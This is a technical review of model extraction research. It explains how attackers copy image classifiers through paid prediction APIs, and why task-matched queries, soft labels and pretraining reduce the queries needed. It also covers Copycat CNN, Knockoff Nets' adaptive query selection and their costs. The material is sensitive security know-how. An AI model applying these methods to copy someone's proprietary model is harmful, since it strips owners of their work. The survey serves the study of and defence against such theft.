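# How Task-Matched Data Reduces the Queries Needed to Copy a Machine Learning Model

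## Model extraction and why off-task queries are wasted

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means training a copy of a machine learning model on the original's answers to queries. Someone sends inputs to a model that another party built and keeps private, records the outputs, and trains their own model on the resulting pairs. Researchers call the original the target model or, often, the victim, and they call the copy a surrogate, substitute, knockoff or thief. For language models the usual term is distillation, which covers copying with or without the owner's permission.

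Extraction requires a prediction service, in which a company keeps a trained model on its own servers and lets customers submit inputs over the internet, often for a fee. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined the services that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML offered at the time; Google's minimum charge was 50 cents per 1,000 queries. A customer might copy a model simply to stop paying for it. Others might use the copy to learn about the private data behind the target, or to find out what gets past a spam or fraud filter. The owner cannot prevent this without shutting down the service, since every answer reveals a little about the model.

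The owner can hope that copying takes too many queries to be worthwhile, but the published figures vary enormously. Most of the image-classifier experiments reviewed in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) used fewer than 50,000 queries, while attacks relying on artificial images usually needed millions. Much of the difference comes from the inputs. A bird-species classifier's answers are most informative when the inputs are photographs of birds. An attacker who has such photographs needs fewer answers because the copy is meant to do the same task, though how many fewer has to be measured by experiment.

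### From queries to a copy

The attacker collects inputs, submits them to the target model and stores each one with the answer it receives. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) call these stored pairs the transfer set in *Knockoff Nets*. The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker can or will send. The attacker then trains the copy on the transfer set in the ordinary way, except that the target's answers replace human-supplied labels. Since the target's own training data is normally out of reach, the attacker has to get inputs from elsewhere, and these inputs are called surrogate data.

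*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) distinguishes an attacker's query budget, the number of calls it can make, from its data budget, the number of distinct prompts it has. An attacker with more prompts than calls must choose among them, and may still use several calls on one prompt. On-task inputs can reduce the number of queries needed even if the attacker never submits them. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) gave an attacker the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, without their labels. Ordinary training on 4,000 of the target's answers produced a copy with 86.5% accuracy. A method that also learned from the unsubmitted images reached 88.0% with 250 answers.

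The answers differ in how much information they give. A hard label gives only the predicted class, such as tern. A soft label gives a probability for every class, perhaps 0.70 for tern, 0.25 for gull and the rest spread over the other classes, so it also shows how close the photograph came to being classified as a gull. Jagielski and colleagues list types of answer between these two, such as the top class with its score or the scores of the top few classes. They also list logits, the raw numbers a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities, which give more information than soft labels.

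How much the richness can matter is easiest to see in logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. For an input $x$ with $d$ features, the probability of the positive class is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

where $w$ is a list of $d$ weights and $\beta$ a single constant. Anyone who sees $p$ can undo the exponential and obtain $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$, a linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues therefore needed only about $d+1$ random inputs to solve for the whole model. They copied a digit classifier on Amazon's service, one they had trained there themselves for the purpose, with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input they tried. When a service returned class labels alone, their attacks on more complex models took up to 100 times as many queries.

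Most copies of image classifiers in the experiments discussed below start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large general dataset. For images this is usually ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The pretrained model already responds to edges, textures and shapes, and the attacker trains it further to match the target's answers.

### How close is the copy?

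Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly. A hard task lowers the target's accuracy as well as the copy's, so researchers often divide the copy's accuracy by the target's to get its relative accuracy. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) trained a target that sorted pictures into 256 everyday categories with 74.6% accuracy, and a copy that reached 72.2%, for a relative accuracy of 0.97 (72.2 / 74.6). When they used the same attack on a target that graded retinal images for diabetic eye disease, the copy reached 53.5% accuracy and the target 71.1%, for a relative accuracy of 0.75.

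Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share of test inputs on which the copy and the target give the same answer, right or wrong. It can differ from accuracy when the target makes mistakes. If the target is right 90% of the time, a copy that always gives the target's answer has 100% agreement and 90% accuracy, while a copy that makes no errors has 90% agreement and 100% accuracy. Accuracy matters to someone who wants a free replacement for the target, while agreement matters to someone who wants to rehearse an attack on it, because the rehearsal is useful only where the two models fail in the same way.

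Both figures depend on the test inputs. Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement on inputs resembling the training data and on inputs drawn evenly from the whole space of possible inputs. The results of two such tests can differ widely. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly extracted the same clothing-image classifier, using the same answers each time and changing only the random elements of training. The resulting models agreed on about 93% of test images but only about 60% of images made of random pixels. Training had left their behaviour largely to chance on noise but not on clothing, so the disagreement on noise wouldn't matter to someone who wanted a clothing classifier.

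Copies that agree with the target about equally often can still disagree with each other on many of the task's own inputs. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, copied a classifier of chest X-rays and then made thousands of slight variants of the copy by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its internal units, a technique called dropout. Agreement with the target stayed near 0.96, but on 30% to 74% of the X-rays, depending on the attack and the dropout rate, at least one variant contradicted the original copy.

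That range counts an image if even one of the 5,000 variants in a setting disagreed. No variant differed from the copy on more than about 4.4% of the images, so two variants picked at random would give most patients the same result. But the few disagreements fall on different patients in different variants, so two copies that agree with the target equally often need not be the same model. Baltz and colleagues regard their figures as conservative because all the variants were close to one copy, which had the same architecture as its target.

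### What the attacker knows about the data

Attackers differ in the inputs they can obtain. The best-placed attackers have in-distribution data, which comes from the same source as the target's training set. For the bird classifier, this would be more photographs from the archive its builders used. Bird pictures from a hobbyists' website would still be on-task data, meaning inputs of the kind the target was built to handle, but the cameras, poses and mix of species would differ. Off-task data is any other real data, such as general photographs of furniture, food and streets. An attacker with no real inputs has to generate synthetic ones. Atli and colleagues and Oliynyk and colleagues both use roughly these four categories, under varying names.

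The borders between these categories are blurry. When a researcher trains the target on half of a dataset and the copy on the other half, authors disagree about whether the attacker has the original data. A general photograph collection used to copy a bird classifier may well contain birds. Some attacks that their inventors call data-free send no real images to the target but rely on an image generator trained on real photographs.

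These ambiguities make results hard to compare across papers. Oliynyk and colleagues gathered 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, of which 47 concern image classifiers. They sorted the 47 by the attacker's data, how detailed the target's answers are, and whether copy and target share an architecture. Of the 24 possible combinations, a quarter have no papers and none has more than 11, and only papers within the same combination can be compared fairly. The least studied kind of data was on-task data from a source other than the target's own, although the reviewers suspect that it is the most practical kind for images.

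Reporting is also incomplete. Twenty-nine of the 47 papers do not state which weights the copy started from, and the query count is often a limit the experimenters set in advance, not the number the attack needed. A raw count does not reflect the difficulty of the task either, so Oliynyk and colleagues propose dividing it by the size of the target's training set. By this measure, most of the experiments used between 0.01 and 1 query per training example, and the data-free attacks that made millions of queries used at least 100.

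### Where the waste comes from

Orekondy and colleagues judge a copy by its performance on the target's own held-out test set, which contains real inputs of the kind the target was built for. The target's answer to a query therefore helps only to the extent that it constrains what the copy will do with such inputs. A bird classifier must assign some species to a photograph of a sofa, but its choice is an accident of training, and reproducing it would not make the copy better at classifying birds.

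In the worst case, matching the target on every input takes an infeasible number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks that return a non-zero value on at most one part in $p^k$ of the input space, where $p$ is the number of values each feature can take and the network is $3k$ units wide. An attacker who does not know where to look needs on the order of $p^k$ queries. For image pixels $p$ is 256, so a network only 30 units wide requires about $10^{24}$ queries. Real networks are not built this way, but the construction suggests how many queries an attacker can save by knowing the right region.

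Shafran and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, make the same point with straight lines. Take a target that separates two classes by a line, and suppose that one parameter describes the line. On their count a boundary takes one more labelled point than it has parameters, so two points suffice. It makes no difference where in the input space the attacker finds them, since the same line governs all of it. Now keep that line in the region where real inputs fall, but let the target follow other lines elsewhere. The whole boundary then has five parameters in one version of the example and nine in another, and the attacker needs 6 or 10 points. The task has not become any harder. The extra four or eight points go into learning lines that no real input will ever meet. (A hard label only shows on which side of a line a point lies, so the counts are better read as a ranking of the cases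 than as a recipe for fixing a line exactly.)

An attacker who could confine queries to the on-task region would still need only two. But according to Shafran and colleagues, the attacker does not know where that region lies, so each query has only some chance of landing in it. If a share $q$ of the queries lands there, getting $k$ useful answers takes $k/q$ queries on average, so two useful answers take 200 queries when the share is 1% and 20,000 when it is 0.01%. Photographs of birds are so rare among all possible arrangements of pixels that blind guessing has no realistic chance of finding one, while task-matched data brings $q$ close to 1.

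The logistic regression that Tramèr and colleagues copied is the opposite extreme. It applies one formula over the entire input space, so random inputs were good enough to copy it, and it didn't matter whether a query was on task. Modern neural networks are closer to the case with many lines. A network of the common ReLU type applies different linear formulas in different regions of the input space, and the formulas for sofas may have little to do with the formulas for terns.

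### A bound from domain adaptation

Learning theory has a general treatment of this problem under the name of domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one kind of input and then face another. A typical case is a spam filter trained on one group's email and applied to a new user's. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on the error such a model can make, for classifiers with two classes. They speak of a source domain and a target domain; since "target" here already means the model under attack, let $Q$ stand for the distribution of the attacker's queries and $T$ for the distribution of the task's real inputs. For every copy $h$ in a class $H$ of possible copies,

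$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_Q(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(Q,T) + \lambda$$

The left side is the copy's error rate on the task's inputs, which is what the attacker cares about. The term $\varepsilon_Q(h)$ is the copy's error rate on inputs like the queries, which training can reduce. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single candidate in $H$ achieves over both distributions. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) treats a small $\lambda$ as an assumption that a user of the bound has to make, because if no candidate does well on both distributions, learning from one can't be expected to help with the other.

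The middle term measures how differently the two distributions expose disagreements between candidates:

$$d_{H\Delta H}(Q,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} \left| \Pr_{x \sim Q}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{x \sim T}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] \right|$$

The divergence is twice the largest gap, across all pairs of possible copies, between how often the two disagree on queries and how often they disagree on real inputs. As an invented example, suppose two candidates disagree on 1% of the queries but on 30% of the real inputs. The queries barely distinguish them, although one may be far worse at the task. Half the divergence is then at least 0.29, so if a copy errs on 2% of queries, the upper bound on its task error is at least 31%, even if $\lambda$ is zero.

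Extraction simplifies the bound, because one labeller, the target model, answers for both distributions. Ben-David and colleagues also give a cruder version with a separate term for the difference between the two domains' labelling rules, and with a single labeller that term vanishes. In the version above, $\lambda$ vanishes too if the target model itself belongs to $H$, as it may when copy and target share an architecture, since the target never disagrees with itself. What remains is

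$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_Q(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(Q,T)$$

where error now means disagreement with the target. If the target lies outside $H$, $\lambda$ stays in the formula as the least disagreement, summed over both distributions, that any candidate can reach. With in-distribution queries $Q$ and $T$ coincide, the divergence is zero, and the copy's error on the task is simply its error on fresh queries.

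This is an upper limit on the copy's error, not a prediction of how many queries the attacker needs. The query budget affects the limit only through how low the attacker can get $\varepsilon_Q$. The pair of candidate models that determines the divergence may be one that training would never produce, so a copy can have much lower error than the bound guarantees. The bound is useful for explaining why more off-task queries can fail to help, because they reduce the error on queries without changing the divergence.

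### Uneven answers

Off-task inputs can also waste queries by spreading unevenly across the target's classes. Suppose the target has ten classes and the copy needs 100 answers in each. If the attacker's pool yields every class equally often, 1,000 queries are enough. But the target may assign most off-task inputs to a few classes. If one class receives only 0.5% of the answers, collecting 100 of them takes an average of about 100 / 0.005 = 20,000 queries. By then the other nine classes have received about 19,900 answers, when 900 would have been enough. An attacker who stopped at 20,000 queries would fall short about half the time, and would need roughly 23,500 to be 95% sure of getting all 100 answers.

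The sum treats each answer as evidence about only one class. This is fair for hard labels but not for soft ones, which is partly why off-task queries are sometimes more useful than the argument so far suggests.

### When off-task answers do inform

Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, attacked a ten-class clothing classifier that returned soft labels. They queried it with only shirts and bags, then tested the copy on the other eight classes. The copy classified 68.7% of those images correctly. When they also excluded query images to which the target had given more than 10% confidence in the missing classes, accuracy fell to 16.9%. Most of the useful information was evidently in the secondary probabilities. For example, if the target gives a shirt a 0.15 probability of being a coat, that is evidence about coats. A copy trained using only handwritten digits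 as queries still reached 66.7% accuracy on clothing, compared with 10% for guessing. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, also reports from its own extraction tests that copies recover meaningful behaviour from badly mismatched data, with both hard and soft labels.

Queries that seem off-task sometimes share classes with the target model. Of the 256 everyday categories in Atli and colleagues' experiment, 42% also appear in ImageNet, so an attacker who queries with ImageNet photographs is sending a good deal of on-task data. Overlap cannot fully explain why such queries work, though, because their copy of a traffic-sign classifier reached a relative accuracy of 0.97 with no shared classes.

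Pretraining probably accounts for much of the rest. Zhang and colleagues sent 10,000 on-task images to a classifier of those same everyday categories that was 78.4% accurate. A copy that started from ImageNet weights reached 78.1%. Copies trained on the same images and answers but started from random weights reached between 20% and 22%, so on-task data did not make up for the lack of pretraining. Against a stronger target, a copy that started from random weights reached 22.4% with 10,000 on-task images and 29.7% with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, a modest gain for ten times the queries.

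Zhang and colleagues conclude that shared pretrained weights give the attacker substantial prior knowledge of the target. If both models build on the same features, the copy mainly has to learn how the target combines them. A photograph of a sofa can reveal something about that combination because it activates some of the same features as a photograph of a bird. In the bound, pretraining in effect narrows the class $H$. Fewer pairs of plausible copies then agree on sofas but disagree on birds, so the divergence between the two kinds of photograph matters less.

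Language models can sometimes pick up a trait from unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to be obsessed with a certain animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on the numbers alone. The second model sometimes took on the obsession. They explained that when two models begin from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs tends to pull it towards the other, whatever the outputs are about. That explanation is now in doubt. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect between models that differ in initial weights, training corpus, size and architecture, while *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it, in its title, to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Whatever the cause, the second model acquired a preference, which is much less to transmit than the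 ability to tell 200 species of bird apart.

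## General photographs as queries: Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets

Before 2018, researchers who copied image classifiers mostly took their queries from the target's own task. Two groups then tried sending large collections of general photographs to classifiers of faces, birds and retinal scans, and the resulting copies came surprisingly close to matching their targets. The services and prices in these papers are dated, but the papers contain some of the few direct comparisons between on-task and off-task queries. Researchers also still use the methods, and Baltz and colleagues ran one of them as a standard attack in 2026.

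### Copying Microsoft's Emotion API

In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) tested whether they could copy a classifier using photographs unrelated to its task. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, was the usual kind of image classifier at the time.) They recorded only the classifier's hard labels. They used the same unrelated images for every target: 3,297,259 from ImageNet and 123,403 from Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They also had a smaller set of on-task images for each target.

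One target was the Emotion API, a paid Microsoft service that named the emotion on a face. Its more expensive tier located faces automatically, while the cheaper one required the customer to specify where the face was. Correia-Silva and colleagues used the cheaper tier and marked the whole of every image as a face, so the service had to pick an emotion even for photographs without one. The on-task queries came from the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces, a collection of posed expressions.

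| | On-task faces | Unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Images sent | 65,660 | 3,420,662 |
| Cost | $6.57 | $342.07 |
| Time | 1 hour 49 minutes | 3 days 23 hours |
| Accuracy of the copy (service: 35.1%) | 35.4% | 34.1% |
| Relative accuracy | 100.8% | 97.3% |

Microsoft charged ten cents per 1,000 images, so the on-task copy cost about a fiftieth as much as the other, and it scored slightly higher. A third copy, trained on the unrelated images and then the faces, reached 34.8%. The service assigned one of its labels, "contempt", to fewer than 60 of the 3.42 million general photographs, and Correia-Silva and colleagues dropped that emotion from the copies.

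Copycat CNN also used three more targets built for the study. One recognised seven facial expressions, one sorted small pictures into nine classes of animals and vehicles, and one decided whether a satellite image showed a pedestrian crossing. The last column of the table below is for a model trained on the on-task images with their original labels instead of the target's answers.

| Task | Target | Copy: on-task images | Copy: unrelated images | Copy: unrelated, then on-task | On-task images, original labels |
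|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 88.7% | 83.4% | 83.0% | 87.4% | 82.5% |
| Objects | 95.3% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 82.1% |
| Crossings | 95.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 95.1% | 92.8% |

On-task images and unrelated photographs worked about equally well as queries for expressions and crossings, but for objects the unrelated photographs gave a better result, 94.0% against 90.0%. The object task also shows that on-task data can be far from in-distribution data. The target's training images and the test images came from CIFAR-10, but the on-task queries came from STL-10, another collection with nearly the same classes. A model trained on STL-10 with its original labels scored only 82.1% on the CIFAR-10 test. Replacing those labels with the target's answers added almost eight points, presumably because the answers reflected what the target had learned from CIFAR-10.

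### Weak points of the price comparison

The apparent fifty-fold saving on the Emotion API is hard to interpret because the service was right on only 35.1% of the test images. At that level, relative accuracy means little. A copy could match the service's score and still disagree with it on every image, if it was right only where the service was wrong and gave a different wrong answer wherever both were wrong. With the object classifier, one model was right on 95.3% of images and the other on 94.0%, so they must agree on at least 89.3%. Correia-Silva and colleagues compared scores, not individual answers. The service's low accuracy also magnifies small differences, since one point of accuracy becomes almost three points of relative accuracy. The two copies differed by 1.3 points of accuracy, or about 16 images if the test set had the 1,236 images that the group later used for the same task.

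The unrelated set was also 52 times larger than the set of faces. The experiment therefore does not show how well 65,660 unrelated photographs would have worked, or whether a few thousand faces would have been enough. By the measure that Oliynyk and colleagues propose, the local expression classifier, which had 55,629 training images, received about 1.2 queries per training image with the faces and 61 with the unrelated photographs.

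The on-task set was also less varied than its size suggests. Correia-Silva and colleagues enlarged their on-task sets by applying 22 kinds of alteration, such as cropping, blurring and rotation, three times each to every picture. Each original and its variants make 67 images, and 65,660 is exactly 67 times 980, so the face images probably came from 980 photographs. The on-task result is more impressive in one way because so few originals were enough, although each altered version still required a query. The same practice may have limited the on-task copy's performance in the object task. STL-10 has 11,700 labelled pictures in the nine classes, and the group's later paper lists 269,100 on-task images for the task, which is 23 versions of each picture.

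In the object task, many of the supposedly unrelated photographs showed objects from the nine classes. These classes include dogs, cats, birds, ships and trucks, which are all common in ImageNet, and most of the nine are also COCO categories. STL-10's own pictures came from ImageNet. The 94.0% copy therefore had access to far more varied on-task data than the 90.0% copy, mixed with many off-task photographs. The result is better evidence that volume and variety help than that off-task queries do.

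The copies' starting weights also complicate the results. All the expression models, including the copy trained only on unrelated photographs, started from a network already trained to recognise faces, so the attacker had on-task knowledge even without on-task queries.

### Seven more tasks

In a second paper, *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2021) repeated the local experiment on seven tasks, this time with about three million unrelated images. Before training, they balanced the classes by duplicating images in the rare ones and discarding some from the common ones. The unrelated images gave higher relative accuracy than the on-task images on every task, even handwritten digits (99.6% against 94.5%), and averaged 98.8% against 88.9%. The widest gap was in recognising 101 human actions, where the unrelated images reached 96.7% and the 101,104 on-task images 58.3%.

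These averages again come from sets of unequal size, with between 11 and 158 unrelated images for every on-task one. For a fairer comparison, Correia-Silva and colleagues also trained copies on smaller samples of the unrelated photographs. The smallest sample, 100,000 photographs, was enough for a relative accuracy above 90% on three tasks. The other four tasks needed the next size up, 500,000. They included detecting pedestrians, where 19,600 on-task images had given 98.6%, and reading house numbers, where 26,032 had given 98.7%. On-task data therefore saved at least four-fifths of the queries for pedestrians and almost three-quarters for house numbers. For traffic signs, the unrelated photographs gave the better copy, as 100,000 of them passed 90% while 30,000 on-task images gave only 84.2%.

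Results on the seven tasks suggest that on-task images matter most when the attacker can make only a few queries. After a copy had been trained on three million unrelated photographs, further training on the on-task set raised its relative accuracy by at most 1.3 points, and slightly lowered it for traffic signs.

By then, the price of the Emotion API had risen tenfold to $1 per 1,000 images. Querying it with one million unrelated photographs, at a cost of about $1,000, gave a relative accuracy of 90.3%, and 1.5 million gave 96.2%. The 65,660 faces would have cost $66 at the new price. The ratio, about 15 to 1, is smaller than in the original comparison, but the comparison still depends on a test that the service mostly failed.

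The attack needed real photographs, though they did not have to match the task. Correia-Silva and colleagues also sent three million images of random pixels to their targets. The returned labels were so uneven that some classes had no examples, and the attack failed.

### Knockoff Nets: fewer queries, fuller answers

*A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls ImageNet a "universal thief" for image tasks because it is varied enough to use against many targets, but lists the first Copycat attack as unsuited to a limited query budget. Orekondy and colleagues also used general photographs and set a budget of 60,000 queries for their main results, but their attacker received soft labels, which give a probability for each class. The attacker did not know the target's training data, its architecture or what its classes meant.

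The four targets classified everyday objects, bird species, indoor scenes and the severity of diabetic eye disease. Targets and copies had the same architecture, ResNet-34, and both started from ImageNet weights. Orekondy and colleagues drew queries from four pools:

- the target's own training images, as a reference case
- 1.2 million ImageNet photographs
- about 550,000 photographs from OpenImages, a collection gathered from the photo-sharing site Flickr
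- a combined pool of 2.2 million images, which contained the other two collections and the training images of all four targets

When the attacker drew images from the pool at random, ImageNet and OpenImages gave similar results, and relative accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. The copies did better on classes that also occurred in the pool, but they still exceeded 70% on the others. Adaptive selection uses the target's earlier answers to choose the next images. The table gives accuracies, all with 60,000 queries except those in the column for the target's own training images.

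| Target | Target accuracy | Own training images (number) | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, adaptive | Combined pool, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 256 classes | 78.8% | 82.6% (23,300) | 75.4% | 76.2% | 82.7% |
| Birds, 200 species | 76.5% | 70.3% (6,000) | 68.0% | 69.7% | 74.7% |
| Scenes, 67 types | 74.9% | 74.4% (14,300) | 66.5% | 69.9% | 76.3% |
| Eye disease, 5 grades | 58.1% | 54.3% (34,100) | 47.7% | 44.6% | 48.3% |

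The columns for the training images and for random ImageNet photographs allow a much cleaner comparison than the Emotion API did, because the answers, the architecture and the starting weights were the same. For birds, about 6,000 matched images gave a better copy than 60,000 general photographs, so matching reduced the queries needed more than ten-fold. The reduction was more than 4.2-fold for scenes, 2.6-fold for objects and 1.8-fold for eye disease. These figures describe the best possible match, since an attacker would rarely have the images the target was trained on.

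### Choosing queries by their answers

Adaptive selection requires labels on the attacker's own images, such as ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Orekondy and colleagues arranged these labels in a tree, with broad groups above single categories. At each branching the method picks a branch $z$ with probability

$$\pi_t(z) = \frac{e^{H_t(z)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{H_t(z')}}$$

where $H_t(z)$ is a running score for that branch and the sum covers the alternatives beside it. When it reaches a single category, it sends four images from that category to the target and computes a reward $r_t$ from the answers. The score of the chosen branch then changes by

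$$\Delta H = \alpha\,(1 - \pi)\,(r_t - \bar r_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability with which the method picked that branch, $\bar r_t$ is the average of recent rewards and $\alpha$ is a step size that shrinks each time the branch comes up. Categories with better-than-average rewards become more likely.

The most useful reward was the target's certainty, meaning the gap between its two highest probabilities. If the target gives a photograph 0.70 for tern and 0.25 for gull, the reward is 0.45. A classifier is usually most certain about the kind of image it was trained on, so a certain answer suggests that the image is on-task. A second reward favours classes that have been rare in recent answers, and a third favours images on which the copy still differs from the target. Researchers who pay people to label data often choose the images on which a model is least certain. Orekondy and colleagues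 tried this too, but it worked worse because the uncertain images tended to be irrelevant.

In the combined pool, adaptive selection reached 68.3% on birds with 10,000 queries, while random selection needed 60,000. This six-fold saving came from finding the on-task images in a large mixed collection. For roughly its first 8,000 queries, adaptive selection mainly chose images from the target's own training set, which made up less than 0.3% of the pool. When these ran out, it moved on to related categories such as ostriches.

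Adaptive selection could gain little when the pool had few relevant images. In one of its better cases, it used OpenImages to reach 57% on birds 1.5 times faster than random selection. It failed on the eye-disease target, where the ImageNet copy scored three points lower than with random selection. That target was confident about every image, relevant or not, so its confidence could not guide the selection.

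Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that describes facial characteristics, for about $30 in queries. This is probably the paper's best-known result, and it used on-task queries. The service returned nothing for a picture without a face, so an off-task query would have wasted money. They used two pools of images, one of 220,000 celebrity portraits and one of 98,000 faces cropped from OpenImages. The copies reached between 0.76 and 0.82 of the service's accuracy, and those trained on the more varied OpenImages faces reached 0.82 on both test sets.

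### The reproduction by Atli and colleagues

Atli and colleagues repeated the random version of the attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each category, in a study that also developed a detector for off-task queries. They kept three of the original tasks and added two, recognising 43 kinds of traffic sign and sorting CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. The last two columns of the table below come from a separate test of hard labels, discussed later.

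| Target | Classes shared with ImageNet | Target accuracy | Copy accuracy | Relative accuracy | Hard-label test: all probabilities | Hard-label test: class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 256 classes | 42% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 0.97 | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds, 200 species | 1% | 77.2% | 70.9% | 0.91 | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Eye disease, 5 grades | 0% | 71.1% | 53.5% | 0.75 | 59.3% | 54.7% |
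| Traffic signs, 43 types | 0% | 98.1% | 94.8% | 0.97 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 0% | 94.6% | 88.2% | 0.93 | 71.1% | 53.6% |

The results for objects and birds agree well with the original ones. The bird copy ended up 6.3 points below its target after 100,000 general photographs, while a copy in the original experiment ended up 6.2 points below after training on 6,000 of the target's own images. The ratio of images, about 17 to 1, is only approximate because the two targets were separate models trained in much the same way, but it is consistent with the lower limit of ten.

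The equal results for objects and traffic signs show that shared classes do not predict success very well. CIFAR-10's count of zero shared classes should be interpreted with care, because its classes are broad and ImageNet's are narrow. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, for example, but no general "dog" category. It has only one horse category besides zebras, and none for deer.

The CIFAR-10 copy fell furthest short of the target on deer, where its accuracy was 84% against the target's 95%, and on horses, where it was 79% against 96%. The target had given few of the 100,000 photographs either label, so the copy had few examples of these classes to learn from. On each of the other eight classes, the copy's accuracy was within nine points of the target's.

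A poor choice of queries could ruin the attack. When Atli and colleagues queried the other four targets with the retinal scans, the copies reached between 3.9% and 41.9% accuracy. ImageNet is as off-task as the retinal scans for a traffic-sign classifier, at least by the number of shared classes, but it covers a thousand kinds of thing, whereas the retinal scans all look much alike.

### Why traffic signs were easy to copy

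The traffic-sign target and its copy had both started from ImageNet weights. A simplified calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose that pretraining gives both models exactly the same features $\varphi(x)$, the 512 numbers that a ResNet-34 computes from an image just before its final layer, and that training on signs changes only this layer. For any two classes $j$ and $k$, the target's probabilities then satisfy

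$$\log\frac{p_j(x)}{p_k(x)} = (w_j - w_k)\cdot\varphi(x) + (b_j - b_k)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constants of the final layer. This is the same trick that made logistic regression so easy to copy. The attacker can compute $\varphi(x)$, so each soft label supplies one linear equation in 513 unknowns for every pair of classes. About 513 photographs would settle them all, and it would make no difference whether any of them showed a traffic sign, as long as their features were different enough to give independent equations. Retinal scans would fail this condition, because similar images give nearly the same equation over and over.

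Training a real target on signs also changes its features, which may be why the attack needed so many more queries. But if the calculation is roughly right, the attack should do much worse against a target that learned its features from scratch. Atli and colleagues tested this with a five-layer traffic-sign classifier trained from scratch, which was 91.5% accurate. The copy reached 54.5%, and relative accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.59. With a nine-layer CIFAR-10 classifier trained from scratch, relative accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.73.

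Besides having different starting weights, these targets were much smaller than the earlier ones, had a different architecture from the copy and used another training method. Architecture alone does not seem to be the main cause, though. When Atli and colleagues copied the pretrained traffic-sign target with a different pretrained architecture, VGG-16, relative accuracy was still 0.92. It was only 0.61 when they used VGG-16 to copy the target trained from scratch. A poster on the same work by Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) accordingly lists the shared pretraining dataset among the attack's limitations.

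Zhang and colleagues found that a copy does badly if it doesn't start from pretrained weights, even when the queries are on-task. The traffic-sign result shows that the success of off-task queries also depends on the target's pretraining. An attacker usually can't check this from outside, so it is hard to predict how well general photographs will work on a given service. Atli and colleagues did not try on-task queries against the targets trained from scratch, so it is unclear how much of the lost performance those queries would have recovered.

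### What hard labels cost

With a hard label the equation above is no longer available, because the secondary probabilities are gone. The last two columns of the table above show the effect. The bird copy fell from 54.8% to 18.0% when the target returned only the predicted class, and the object copy from 68.5% to 41.9%. Traffic signs lost less than one point. (The copies that received all the probabilities scored differently here than in the main experiment, with birds 16 points lower, so only the two columns of the hard-label test should be compared with each other.)

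Atli and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the number of classes, because a single label omits more information when there are 200 alternatives. This explanation fits the results for birds and everyday objects, but not those for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and lost 17.5 points, or traffic signs, which have 43 classes and lost almost nothing.

Orekondy and colleagues found a milder effect on their 256-class object target. Copies trained on hard labels kept between 76% and 84% of the accuracy of copies trained on full probabilities, compared with 61% in the reproduction. Copies trained on the top two probabilities kept 91%, and those trained on the top five kept 96%. Commercial services often return the top ten or twenty, so an attacker might lose little accuracy there. However, some of those services choose among more than 10,000 labels, and none of these studies tested a target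 that large.

The two Copycat papers produced close copies using only hard labels. The three million queries explain only part of this. In the 2021 experiments, 100,000 hard labels gave a relative accuracy above 90% on CIFAR-10 without its frog class. Atli and colleagues sent the same number of photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier and got 0.57. One known difference is that Correia-Silva and colleagues balanced the classes before training, which Atli and colleagues mention only as something a realistic attacker might do. If that accounts for much of the gap, some of the apparent disadvantage of off-task queries came from how the experimenters used the answers.

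## Inferring what an undocumented model is for

An attacker must know a model's task before collecting on-task data, but learning it usually takes no effort. A company that sells a classifier wants customers to understand it, so the documentation describes the task, the outputs include class names such as "contempt", and the input rules specify a photograph, a recording or a piece of text. The attacker can also use this description to help filter a public text collection. Even Gu and Chen, who study models of unknown purpose in *GAN-based Domain Inference Attack* (2022), accept that someone attacking a public service will normally know the task.

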